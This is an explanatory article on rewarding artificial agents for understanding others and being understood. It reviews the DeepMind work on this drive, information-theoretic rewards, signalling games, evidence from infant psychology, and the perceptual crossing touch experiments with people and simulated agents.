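# Intrinsic motivation for artificial agents to model others and be modelled

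## Background: what it means to reward an agent for understanding and being understood

An agent (a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them) trained with intrinsic motivation generates some or all of its own reward, instead of getting all of it from completing a task. Most work on intrinsic motivation rewards curiosity, which means the agent is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations or finding events it cannot yet predict. A smaller body of work applies the idea to other agents. It covers a *drive to understand*, a reward for learning to predict the world or other agents, and a *drive to be understood*, a reward for signs that another agent has recognised one's own behaviour, goals or beliefs.

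The central study is *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It suggests that people want to understand and to be understood even when they gain nothing else by it. It then tests several rewards based on these two desires on pairs of simulated agents that meet only through touch.

### Reinforcement learning and its two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. The quantity to maximise is

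J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that chance might bring, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies three steps ahead is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, now. Nothing else in the set-up fixes what the agent will end up doing, so the choice of reward carries a great deal of weight.

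*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic reward as one that comes from outside and relates directly to the task, such as the score in a game. An intrinsic reward is largely separate from any particular task. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates the difference with two students who do the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. They look alike from the outside, but if grades were abolished, only the first would have a reason to continue.

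An agent can have both motives at once. The usual recipe, in the form that Yu and colleagues give, is a weighted sum:

r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext

Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary task-driven agent, and setting it to 1 gives an agent with no task. Engineers mostly use a value in between because task rewards can be too rare to learn from. In Aubret and colleagues' example, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores only on finding an object or reaching a room's exit, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never does either. A bonus for exploring gives it something to learn from until it does. The DeepMind experiments mostly omit the task reward because they test whether agents will seek each other out for its own sake.

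Programmers write both intrinsic and extrinsic reward functions, and both feed the same learning algorithm. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) distinguishes them by why the agent acts rather than by where the reward comes from. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, Belikov (2026) gives a stricter test, under which a reward is intrinsic if the agent could compute it from what it observes during its own lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. An intrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's history. A coin in a game is worth one point every time, but a bonus for surprise at finding the coin shrinks as the agent comes to expect it.

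### Putting a number on influence

Before anyone can reward an agent for influencing another, they have to turn influence into a quantity. The usual choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The definition is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about it before we know anything else, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. For a discrete variable, the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

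Suppose an observer watches two agents, A and B, for 100 moments and notes whether A moved and whether B moved straight afterwards.

| | B moves next | B stays still | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moved | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A stayed still | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

B moves half the time overall, so its entropy is 1 bit. When A moves, B moves with probability 0.8 and stays still with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. When A stays still, the probabilities swap and the entropy is the same. Knowing what A did therefore removes 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of uncertainty about B, which is the mutual information. It would be zero if every cell held 25, and 1 bit if B always copied A.

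The mutual information would also be a full bit if B always did the opposite of A, because B's action would still be fully predictable from A's. If B moved at every moment, it would drop to zero, however closely B was attending, because there would be no uncertainty about B's behaviour to remove. An agent rewarded for mutual information therefore has a reason to vary its behaviour. The measure is also symmetrical. It does not show which agent led, or whether both were responding to some third thing. A designer has to determine that from timing or by other means.

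Rewards built on this quantity existed before anyone applied them to social behaviour. The best known is empowerment, the greatest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and what follows from them. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a grid with four free neighbouring squares has an empowerment of 2 bits, since its choice fully determines which of the four it ends up in. An agent can have empowerment without other agents present, for example through control of a light switch. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to groups, and includes an "altruistic" agent that picks actions to maximise another agent's empowerment. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for its effect on what other agents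 do, and describe this reward as a social form of empowerment.

### Ability, payment and drive

An agent may be able to model others without having any drive to do so. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats understanding other agents as a capability that cooperation requires. One of its examples is a self-driving car that has to judge whether a fast-walking pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. A car could have this skill and still never go out of its way to learn about pedestrians.

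Agents often have a reason to model others because their task rewards it. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to test reasoning about other minds, each player sees everyone's hand except their own and has to infer their own cards from the others' moves. Players who model their partners well score better, so the score rewards modelling. One paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds exploration bonuses to Hanabi agents and reports better play. The bonuses help the agents find out what the game rewards, but their reason to model other players is still the score. An intrinsic drive to understand others would remain after the game and its scoring ended.

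Jaques and colleagues partly separated the ability to predict other agents from the drive to influence them. In two apple-gathering games, they gave agents an extra network that learned to predict what the other agents would do next. For some agents this was only a training exercise, while for others the predictions were also used to calculate a reward for influencing the rest of the group. The exercise alone improved the group's harvest over that of plain agents, and adding the influence reward consistently improved it further. Since every agent was also collecting apples, the comparison provides little evidence about what the drive would do without another task.

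The DeepMind paper makes a similar distinction for language models. It argues that a system like ChatGPT may be said to understand language, but does not want to be understood enough to invent a new one. This argument concerns a network that learns by predicting the next word. Developers now also train such models by reinforcement learning, commonly on people's preferences between answers, but this again rewards performance on a task. The model earns reward for a good answer, and being understood matters to the extent that it makes the answer better.

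### Signalling games, where success pays both sides

The standard model of how communication gets started is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in *Convention* (1969). He was working on an old puzzle about how words could get their meanings by convention when people would seem to need words to agree on the convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes his answer, a theory of convention that requires no agreement, spoken or tacit.

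The game has two players. The sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on how well the act fits the state. *Communication and Representation* (2020) gives a sample set of payoffs, with the sender's first and the receiver's second:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
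| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Act 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Act 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the three states are equally likely, a receiver who ignores the signals can do no better than always choosing act 1 (or always act 3), for an average payoff of 5/3, or about 1.7. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds with the best act, both players average (5 + 2 + 5)/3 = 4. With three signals, six codes work equally well, and the one the players settle on is their convention. With any of these codes, the mutual information between states and acts is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, the most that three equally likely states allow.

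In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) used simulations to test how much communication depends on shared payoffs. They generated 1,500 random three-state games at each of ten levels of agreement between the sender's preferences and the receiver's. They started every game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, let the more successful strategies spread, and checked whether the receiver's acts ended up carrying information about the states. Communication rarely evolved when the two sides had no common interest. The share of runs in which it evolved rose steadily with common interest, and when interests fully matched, it was by far the most likely outcome. It never evolved in 165 of the games with full common interest, but in all of those one act was best in every state, so the receiver had no use for a message. The threshold for counting a run as successful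 was low (anything above a thousandth of a bit), and the simulations used evolving populations, not learning neural networks. Still, the results fit the intuition that communication does best when both sides benefit from it.

Fernando and colleagues see the payoff table in a signalling game as a limitation, because somebody outside the game has to write it. The table gives the players a reason to communicate and defines what counts as having communicated. They want to explain how people keep inventing new games of this sort "for the sheer joy of it", with no one to draw up the table. They make the same complaint about the work of Jaques and colleagues, in which communication did emerge, but from an extrinsic reward that all the agents shared. That description is slightly inaccurate, because each agent learned from its own reward, but the complaint still holds. In one of the two games, the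 speakers learned best when the influence reward alone trained their messages, but the listeners still chose their actions to get apples, and had reason to heed a message only when it helped them do so.

The DeepMind paper arguably just moves the source of reward from outside the agents to inside them. Two agents that both earn reward for influencing each other have a common interest by construction, and given Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's findings, it would be unsurprising if they began to coordinate. But the internal reward removes the need to list states and correct acts in advance, so in principle one reward function could work in many different surroundings. The version tested falls short of that, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers fixed by hand which events count towards the mutual information.

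### Only the agent's own data

Without a payoff table, the sender needs another way to tell whether it has been understood. Fernando and colleagues require the reward to depend only on the agent's own observations, actions, predictions and internal states. The reward cannot depend on the other agent's internal states, and it can depend on the other agent's actions only as the first agent perceives them. They impose this restriction for biological plausibility. An infant has no access to its mother's neurons, so whatever makes her attention rewarding must depend on what the infant can see, hear, feel and do.

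The condition excludes much earlier work. Some simulations of the same touch task selected agents for staying close to each other, which requires an "oracle" that already knows where the other agent is. The first version of the influence reward also fails the condition, because Jaques and colleagues computed it during training by consulting the other agent's policy directly. Their later version comes much closer, because each agent learns its own model of the others from watching them and uses it to estimate how they would have reacted had it acted differently. The DeepMind researchers want to avoid even this "what if" reasoning, because the drive seems to be present shortly after birth.

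Under this condition, an agent can only earn reward for signs of having been understood. A mindless mechanism that happened to respond in the right pattern would satisfy the reward as well as a partner would. A good reward function is therefore one that objects rarely satisfy and other agents often do, which an experiment can check. The condition also permits an agent to draw on its own internal states, which might let it be rewarded for getting across something it has worked out. The reward functions in the study do not yet use this option and have no direct access to the hidden layers of the agents' networks.

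### Engagement with each other, and engagement about something else

Developmental psychologists distinguish two stages in how infants come to share experience with other people. In *primary intersubjectivity*, a baby and a parent trade looks, sounds and expressions, and each adjusts to the other. *Secondary intersubjectivity* adds something outside the pair. The child points at a dog and checks that the parent is looking at it too, and later says "dog". Joint attention and language belong to this second stage because both are about something other than the two people involved.

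Fernando and colleagues set a different standard for each kind. For the primary kind, they consider it necessary but not sufficient that a candidate drive lead two agents that both have it to settle into frequent interaction without outside reward. The standard for the secondary kind is much more demanding, because the agents would have to invent signs or performances together that refer to other things in the world.

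Their experiments cover only the first. The two simulated agents move along a circular line with no object on it that both can touch, so they have nothing to point at or talk about. The paper says that the task, by design, leaves "absolutely no scope" for secondary intersubjectivity. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), a follow-up essay from two months later, calls the secondary kind the more significant challenge. It proposes rewarding an agent for the mutual information between its private state and some public representation that a person could decode. It suggests existing interpretability methods as a way to build this, but does not test such an agent.

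## Evidence that people want to understand and be understood

Fernando and colleagues think that evolution gave people a motive to understand and be understood for its own sake. Their evidence comes mostly from infants, with some from apes, deaf children and adults. Much of it has another possible explanation, because a baby who wants care, attention or a predictable world often behaves like one who wants to be understood.

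### How such a motive could have evolved

The proposed route is the Baldwin effect, which J. M. Baldwin described in 1896: a skill that individuals at first have to learn can become innate over many generations. Learning does not change anyone's genes. But if a skill is valuable enough, people born with traits that help them learn it sooner will leave more descendants, and eventually children may need little or no learning to acquire it.

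In their June 2025 essay, Fernando and colleagues picture small foraging bands that had to signal where prey was, divide up work and keep track of debts. Understanding one another would have helped them get food and stay safe. A child who also enjoyed it would presumably have practised more and learned faster, so selection could have favoured the enjoyment itself. Later generations would then have sought mutual understanding even when it brought no practical benefit. The motive could therefore have spread because it was useful, even though individuals seek understanding for its own sake, much as people enjoy sweet food without thinking about energy.

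The essay also suggests that childcare may have been a more constant evolutionary pressure than hunting. Human babies are helpless, and in extended families they had to win care from several adults. Selection would have favoured babies who sought attention and empathy, and the motive to be understood could have developed from that tendency. This account makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because it predicts that infants will also want care and attention.

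Models of language evolution, which the essay cites, show that learned skills can become partly innate in this way, but not that this one did. A direct test would be the thought experiment in the April paper, in which robots raise a group of newborns on a desert island without human contact. If the children invented a language within one generation, something in their genes would have to account for it. If they did not, language would also need a tradition to start from. Nobody can run this experiment, so the case depends on evidence from children who grow up among people.

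### Sharing for the sake of sharing

The idea of a specifically human motive comes largely from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. His term *shared intentionality* covers joint goals, joint attention and beliefs that people knowingly hold in common. Fernando and colleagues report his view that children find collaboration rewarding in itself, sometimes more so than achieving its goal. By the end of their first year, children point at things and show them to adults, apparently just to share the experience. Chimpanzees gesture to ask for things or to get attention, but Tomasello argues that they do not ask questions and do not grasp that someone might want to help them by telling them something.

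Pointing seems to be the infant behaviour that comes closest to showing a motive to be understood. A child who points at a passing dog does not get the dog, but may still want the adult's attention or a smile. That explanation would be less convincing if the child kept pointing until the adult looked at the dog, even when the adult was already looking at the child. Pointing is also part of secondary intersubjectivity, which the DeepMind simulations leave out.

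The comparison with apes has a different weakness, because apes may want to share their inner states but lack the ability. The June essay notes that some animals decline difficult memory tests or look for more information when they are unsure, so they can monitor their own knowledge to some extent. It concludes that they have no motivation to share it. But inventing a sign for an inner state probably takes more than noticing that state. The April paper allows that other primates may have a drive towards shared intentionality, while the June essay describes the urge as unique to humans.

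Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner raised a more basic objection in *The challenges of joint attention* (2006), which the April paper quotes. They found Tomasello "relatively elusive" about what the "sharing motivation" consists of, and asked how a brain recognises that an experience is shared and what is special about a joint intention. Without answers, the theory comes close to explaining that children share because they want to share. Anyone who writes a reward function has to be more specific, because the program needs a rule for when to give reward and how much. The DeepMind rewards are in effect candidate answers to Kaplan and Hafner. If one succeeded, it would show only that such a rule can produce social behaviour, since infants might use a different rule.

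### Exchanges between infants and parents

Colwyn Trevarthen studied infants of two to three months face to face with their mothers. The April paper describes how the mother tries to catch the baby's eye, mirrors its expressions, and holds back when it seems ready to make a sound. The two take turns and synchronise in what Trevarthen called protoconversations. Fernando and colleagues take this original case of primary intersubjectivity as support for an inborn drive.

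In this description, however, the mother does much of the coordinating. An adult who fits her turns around a baby's could produce an orderly exchange even if the baby had little sense of taking turns. Other studies in the paper suggest that infants contribute too. Six-week-olds time their gaze to adults' speech, and two-month-olds raise their arms when someone is about to pick them up. Raising the arms shows that the baby can predict the adult, but a baby could learn to do this simply because it wants to be held.

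The still-face experiment, which Edward Tronick and four colleagues introduced in 1978, deliberately interrupts such an exchange. *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*, a meta-analysis, describes three stages: the adult plays with the infant as usual, then keeps a neutral face and stops responding, then resumes normal play. More than 80 studies have used the procedure. Their pooled results confirm that during the still face infants look at the adult less and show less positive and more negative emotion. Some of the effect persists after play resumes.

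Psychologists agree on the effect much more than on its cause. Scientific American's *Ed Tronick and the "Still Face Experiment"* notes that no theory has fully explained it. The infant may be upset at losing an attentive carer, or because an expected reaction did not come. The infant may also be caught between contradictory messages, an idea in the title of Tronick's 1978 paper, because an adult who faces a baby seems to invite interaction but then offers none. The infants' attempts to get the adult to respond again are consistent with a wish to be understood, but equally consistent with these explanations.

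The April paper reports that in Lynne Murray's delayed-video experiment (1985), infants became very distressed when video showed them their caregiver's responses with a delay of only 30 seconds. The caregiver's face was as lively as before, but her responses no longer fitted what the baby was doing, so the loss of a friendly face cannot be the whole explanation. Loss of control or predictability still could be, because a baby might also be upset by a toy that stopped reacting to its kicks. An experiment that delayed an object's responses in the same way would help separate that explanation from a social one.

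Daniel Stern's account of early development, also in the April paper, suggests how a simple preference could draw infants towards people. In their first months, infants attend more to events that follow predictably from their own movements, but after about three months they attend more to events that follow imperfectly, as other people's responses do. A baby with this later preference would spend a lot of time engaging with people, without needing any idea of what it means to be understood.

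### Whether newborns imitate

Fernando and colleagues also write that infants only 45 minutes old try hard to copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. This claim matters because they propose that the drive is present soon after birth. The evidence on newborn imitation is much more divided than their summary suggests.

*Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977) reported imitation in babies two to three weeks old. In the first experiment, an adult showed six babies four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers one after another. Judges watched video of each baby without knowing which gesture it had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be copying them. They judged each gesture more likely when the baby had just seen it than when the baby had seen any of the others.

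A second experiment, with twelve babies, guarded against the possibility that the adult had unintentionally repeated gestures until a baby happened to match them. The babies sucked on a pacifier while they watched, and the adult removed it only after returning to a blank face. The babies still stuck out their tongues more after seeing a tongue than after seeing an open mouth, and opened their mouths more after seeing an open mouth. The researchers did not tell parents the purpose of the study because, in earlier work, parents who knew the purpose had practised the gestures with their babies at home.

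The April paper cites a later study, *Imitation in Newborn Infants* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1989), which tested 40 babies averaging about 41 hours old, the youngest about 13 hours. Each baby watched an adult stick out their tongue at intervals for four minutes and rotate their head for another four. On average, the babies stuck out their tongues 6.73 times during the tongue display and 4.67 times during the head display. They moved their heads 8.33 times during the head display and 4.68 times during the tongue display. Twenty babies made each gesture more often while watching an adult make it than while watching the other gesture, and only two showed the opposite pattern for both. Another 53 babies started the test but did not finish it, mostly because they cried, fell asleep or spat up, which was a normal loss rate for studies of newborns.

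These experiments compared each gesture with only a few others. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) made many more comparisons in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They recruited 106 infants and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age with nine human gestures and two moving objects, including a spoon that poked out of a tube. After they excluded babies who slept or cried, 64 remained for the analysis over time. If infants were imitating, they should have stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone do the same than when they saw any of the other ten displays.

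The infants stuck out their tongues more often when the adult did so than when they saw the spoon or a hand gesture, but they did it just as often when the adult opened her mouth, smiled or looked sad. The researchers reproduced the earlier positive result at 1 week and 9 weeks when they compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, but not when they compared it with the happy face. They tested nine gestures at each of four ages. In 14 of these 36 tests, infants produced the matching gesture more than they did for at least one comparison display, but in none did they produce it more than for all of them.

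Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) argued in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* that 11 design flaws had biased the original study towards finding no imitation. They reanalysed the same data and found imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls this reanalysis statistically liberal and points out that they chose it after the fact. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* suggests that the findings conflict because most studies with negative results tested babies after their first week. That would limit the ability to a short period, which is a weaker claim than many theories of social development have relied on.

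Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, infants made the matching gesture more than the control gesture, by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96), which is normally considered a medium to large effect. None of the 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had proposed explained why studies disagreed. Results did differ by the researchers' institution, and six of sixteen groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which would happen if small studies with negative results often went unpublished. Davis and colleagues conclude that either some unrecorded detail of method matters or the effect is an artefact of flexible analysis. All seven had also worked on the 2016 study, so they had a stake in the question, as did the critics who reanalysed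 that study.

Newborn imitation is therefore weak support for an inborn social drive. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concludes from the 2016 results that people learn to imitate. Her view is relevant because Fernando and colleagues borrow her term "cognitive gadgets" for the social abilities they have in mind. Even if newborns do imitate, copying a tongue movement would show that they can match what they see, but not whether they want the adult to notice. The other evidence from infants does not depend on newborn imitation, and a drive that appears at two months could still be largely innate.

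### Deaf children, autistic people and adult speakers

The closest real case to the desert island is homesign, the sign systems that profoundly deaf children invent when nobody has taught them a sign language. Fernando and colleagues take it as evidence of a drive to communicate, though they acknowledge that these children can see other people using language and have had plenty of social contact. The June essay adds Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, who started school at eleven with no language. Joseph could draw and learn noughts and crosses, but he could not grasp the idea of a question. Sacks thought Joseph had an anguished sense that something was missing.

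Homesign is strong evidence that children want to communicate, because they create a communication system without having one to copy. It is weaker evidence about why they want to, because signs also get a child food, help and company. Signs that comment on something, when the child has nothing to gain, would be better evidence than signs that request something. Sacks's moving description of Joseph is one observer's interpretation of a boy who could not yet say what he felt.

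The two DeepMind papers treat autism differently. The April paper suggests that autistic and non-autistic people may establish mutual awareness in different ways, and cites evidence that some autistic people coordinate better with each other. On this view, both groups could be fully motivated to understand and be understood, and the difficulty would lie in the mismatch between their methods. The June essay instead cites a theory that autism partly involves a reduction in this motivation. Autism cannot straightforwardly support the hypothesis until researchers settle which explanation is right.

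For adults, the essay cites research on conversation. Speakers adjust what they say to what a listener knows, and keep revising a description until both people have the same thing in mind. The essay also cites brain-imaging work in which the activity of speakers' and listeners' brains becomes coupled in time when a conversation goes well. It says this coupling occurs in regions that respond to reward, and proposes that people have an internal "understanding-monitor". But a speaker who needs the listener to pick out the right object has a practical reason to revise a description, whether or not being understood is pleasant. The touch task removes most such reasons, and adults playing it still spend most of their time with each other, although the experimenters had asked them to detect the other player.

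### The puzzle of consciousness

The June essay applies the hypothesis to David Chalmers's "meta-problem", which is to explain why people think there is a "hard problem" of consciousness. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all, such as the way red looks. Fernando and colleagues address only the meta-problem. They answer that people think there is a hard problem because they want to be understood more completely than any form of communication allows.

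The essay first claims that the motive to understand and be understood led people to invent words, pictures and other public ways of expressing private experience. These carry only a small part of that experience. The essay estimates that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while someone reading four words a second takes in about 190, counting six characters to a word and eight bits to a character. On these figures the ratio is about 50,000 to one, which is nearly five orders of magnitude rather than the two the essay states. Most explanations succeed once the audience grasps the relevant pattern. When people try to explain what red is like, they want the audience to grasp the experience itself, so something always seems to be missing.

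Andy Clark and colleagues instead explain the puzzle by what happens within a single brain. They argue that the brain treats judgements such as "this is red" as nearly certain but can imagine many different explanations for them, so it comes to regard redness as mysterious in its own right. Fernando and colleagues reply that people first needed a shared word for red, and that Clark's account leaves out the social motive for creating one.

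The essay adds little independent evidence for that motive. Words would leave out most of an experience whatever people's reason for describing it, so this loss could be puzzling even without any special wish to be understood. The motive might explain why people keep trying to convey their experiences, and the essay reads myths of perfect communion from many cultures as signs of it, but stories can express a wish without showing that it is innate. The essay also acknowledges that its explanation "does not touch the logic of the hard problem itself". Even if the explanation is right about why people find consciousness puzzling, a complete physical description of the brain might still leave experience unexplained.

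## The perceptual crossing task in people and in simulated agents

Fernando and colleagues simulate a touch task called the perceptual crossing task. The two players cannot see or hear each other. They can only move left or right and feel a buzz when they touch something. Psychologists designed the task to study how people recognise one another under these conditions.

### The original experiment

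Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart reported the experiment in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Lenay and Stewart describe it again, step by step, in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012). Ten pairs of people took part, and the members of each pair sat blindfolded in separate rooms, with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a set of small pins. The mouse moved a 4-pixel-wide cursor along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to make a circle. When the cursor touched something, the pins buzzed the finger. The buzz was either on or off and felt the same whatever the cursor had touched.

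Each player could touch three things: the partner's cursor, a fixed object and the partner's shadow. When the two cursors met, both players felt the buzz. The fixed object was also 4 pixels wide. Each player had their own, in a different place, and could not feel the partner's. The shadow moved with the partner's cursor, always 50 pixels to its right. A player who touched the shadow felt a buzz, but the partner felt nothing.

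The experimenters told the players that they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not that the moving object copied the partner. The players had to click the mouse whenever they judged that they had met their partner.

In *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022), Lerique compares the set-up to eye contact. When the two cursors touch, the players are like two people looking each other in the eye, while touching the shadow is like looking at someone who is looking away. The shadow moves exactly as a person does, so a player cannot identify the partner from movement alone. The only difference is that the partner can feel the player and respond.

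The researchers attributed each click to whatever had caused the buzzes in the two seconds before it. The last column of the table shows each object's share of the clicks divided by its share of the contacts.

| What the player touched | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other player | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| The other player's shadow | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| The fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

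Two thirds of the clicks were correct because players touched their partner more than three times as often as the shadow. For a given number of contacts, they were about four times as likely to click for something that moved as for the fixed object, but no more likely to click for the partner than for the shadow, which suggests that they could not recognise their partner.

The table also qualifies Fernando and colleagues' remark that human pairs spend most of their time interacting with each other. It counts contacts, not time, and only slightly more than half of the contacts were with the partner, while a third were with a stationary object.

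### How players find each other without recognising each other

When people exploring by touch feel something, they tend to turn back and pass over it again. Lenay and Stewart use this habit to explain the result. Suppose A is at pixel 300 and B is at pixel 250, moving right. B's shadow is also at 300, so A feels a buzz and turns back to find its source. B has felt nothing, so it keeps going. By the time A returns to 300, B may have reached 280 and its shadow 330, so A finds nothing at 300.

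Suppose that A and B themselves meet at 300. Both feel the buzz, overshoot a little, and turn back, so they meet again. This can go on indefinitely, and the meeting point can drift along the circle as they move. Lenay and Stewart call the pattern an attractor, a state the pair tends to stay in once it gets there. Each player only has to keep searching around whatever caused the last buzz, and doesn't have to know that the other is a person.

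A fixed object can hold a player's attention in the same way, but the player can soon work out that the buzz always comes from the same place. Players mostly clicked when they had felt many buzzes in two seconds from something they could not locate precisely. This rule is sensible, but it fails if B is searching back and forth around a fixed object 50 pixels to A's left, because B's shadow then moves back and forth around A, and A is likely to click on it. Lenay and Stewart conclude that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds". In *Perceptual crossing*, Auvray and Rohde (2012) argue more generally that some social phenomena arise only when people interact in real time, and that studying individual abilities cannot explain them.

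People can learn to recognise the partner if the objects differ in some way. In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart replaced the buzz with a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell, and asked 20 participants to work out which sound belonged to the partner, which to the moving object and which to the fixed one. The sounds changed places in every session, so participants must have learned which was the partner's from how each source behaved. In two of the four sessions the moving object was the usual shadow, and in the other two it replayed the partner's earlier movements. Participants matched all three sounds correctly in 60 of 80 individual sessions. In the last session 85% of them did so, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the partner and the moving object.

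The preference for the partner can also be much weaker than in the original experiment. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism*, participants met the partner 96.4 times on average (about 39% of encounters), the shadow 86.0 times (about 35%) and the fixed object 62.0 times. An object's movement had a large effect on how often people met it, and its ability to respond had a smaller one. Mutual contact may therefore hold a pair together more or less strongly depending on details of the set-up or on who is playing.

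### Teams, turn-taking and following

In the original experiment, the players searched for each other without a shared goal, but later researchers turned the task into a team game. *The Feeling Is Mutual* describes a version in which each pair chose a team name and played 20 rounds of 60 seconds. Each player could click only once per round. A correct click won the team a point and a wrong one lost it a point, but nobody learned the score during play. After each round, the players rated how clearly they had been aware of the other person.

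The study's full title summarizes its finding that players had a clearer sense of the other person when they recognized each other, but not when only one recognized the other. This is interesting for a theory about wanting to be understood, because a player's experience seems to have depended partly on whether the partner had noticed them. A simpler explanation, though, is that long and lively contact would make both players more likely to click correctly and make the contact feel clearer, whether or not either of them sensed that the other had noticed them.

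*A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* (Kojima et al., 2017) examines how players move at about the time they become aware of each other. It distinguishes active touch, in which a player moves over the other, from passive touch, in which a player keeps still while the other moves. Fernando and colleagues cite it for the finding that pairs take turns leading and following, and mention other pairs who played dance-like games in which they anticipated each other. They build the difference between moving and keeping still into their rewards for imitation and influence.

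Other variants changed the players' task. In *ShareYourReality*, Puttur Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues (2024) report that people could follow each other's movements by touch alone on a modified line, and that the task also works in two dimensions. All these studies show that people can coordinate using only a one-bit signal, at least when told to find or follow each other.

### Simulated agents selected for closeness

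Before anyone tried to give agents a social reward in this task, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007) produced agents that could do it. In *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, they used evolutionary robotics, which imitates natural selection. They started with small neural networks with random settings, scored each one's performance, and made slightly altered copies of the best. Over many generations, the networks improved without anyone programming a strategy.

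The simulated circle was 600 units around, so two agents could never be more than 300 units apart. The score was

F = (1/T) Σ (1 − d(t)/300)

where T is the length of the trial and d(t) is the distance between the agents at time t. Two agents that stayed together throughout would score 1, and two that stayed on opposite sides of the circle would score 0. Agents that wandered independently would be 150 units apart on average and score about 0.5.

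Initially, the agents evolved to stop at the first thing they touched. This worked surprisingly well, because when one agent stopped at its fixed object, its partner often found it there, but it failed whenever both agents stopped at the wrong things. The agents developed the back-and-forth searching seen in people only when the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that human reaction times may play a similar role. If so, people with longer delays should make wider sweeps around a target, which an experiment could test.

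The evolved agents soon learned to avoid the shadow, but had more trouble telling the partner from the fixed object. Two agents that keep turning back towards each other meet at roughly the same place each time, much as one agent repeatedly meets a fixed object. The agents distinguished the partner from the object by how long contact lasted. Two agents approaching each other at equal speeds pass in half the time one of them would take to pass a stationary object of the same width, so the partner seems smaller. When the researchers shrank the fixed object, the agents mistook it for a partner.

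People seem unlikely to rely on the same trick, but Di Paolo and colleagues point out that the human data show a similar pattern. Players touched the fixed object about twice as often as the shadow, even though they rarely mistook the fixed object for a person. The two players' movements together kept contact with the shadow from lasting, but each player had to work out alone that the fixed object was fixed.

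### Live partners and recordings

Di Paolo and colleagues built a second simulation to resemble Murray's video experiments with babies, in a version that replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording. Psychologists often infer that the babies can detect whether she is responding to them. In the simulation, an agent met a live partner and then a replay of that partner's movements. The circle became a line with a wall at each end, and there were no shadows or fixed objects. The agent's score in each pairing was

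(crossings with the live partner) × (20 − crossings with the recording)

with each count capped at 20. An agent that crossed the live partner 15 times and the recording 5 times would score 15 × 15 = 225. If it crossed both 15 times, it would score only 75.

The evolved agents could tell a live partner from a recording, apparently without analysing the partner's movements. When a live pair drifted slightly out of step, the partner's next movement corrected the error. A recording could not make these corrections, so small errors grew until the agent lost contact and moved away. This happened even when the agent started from exactly the same position and internal state in both tests, because random noise in its sensors put it out of step.

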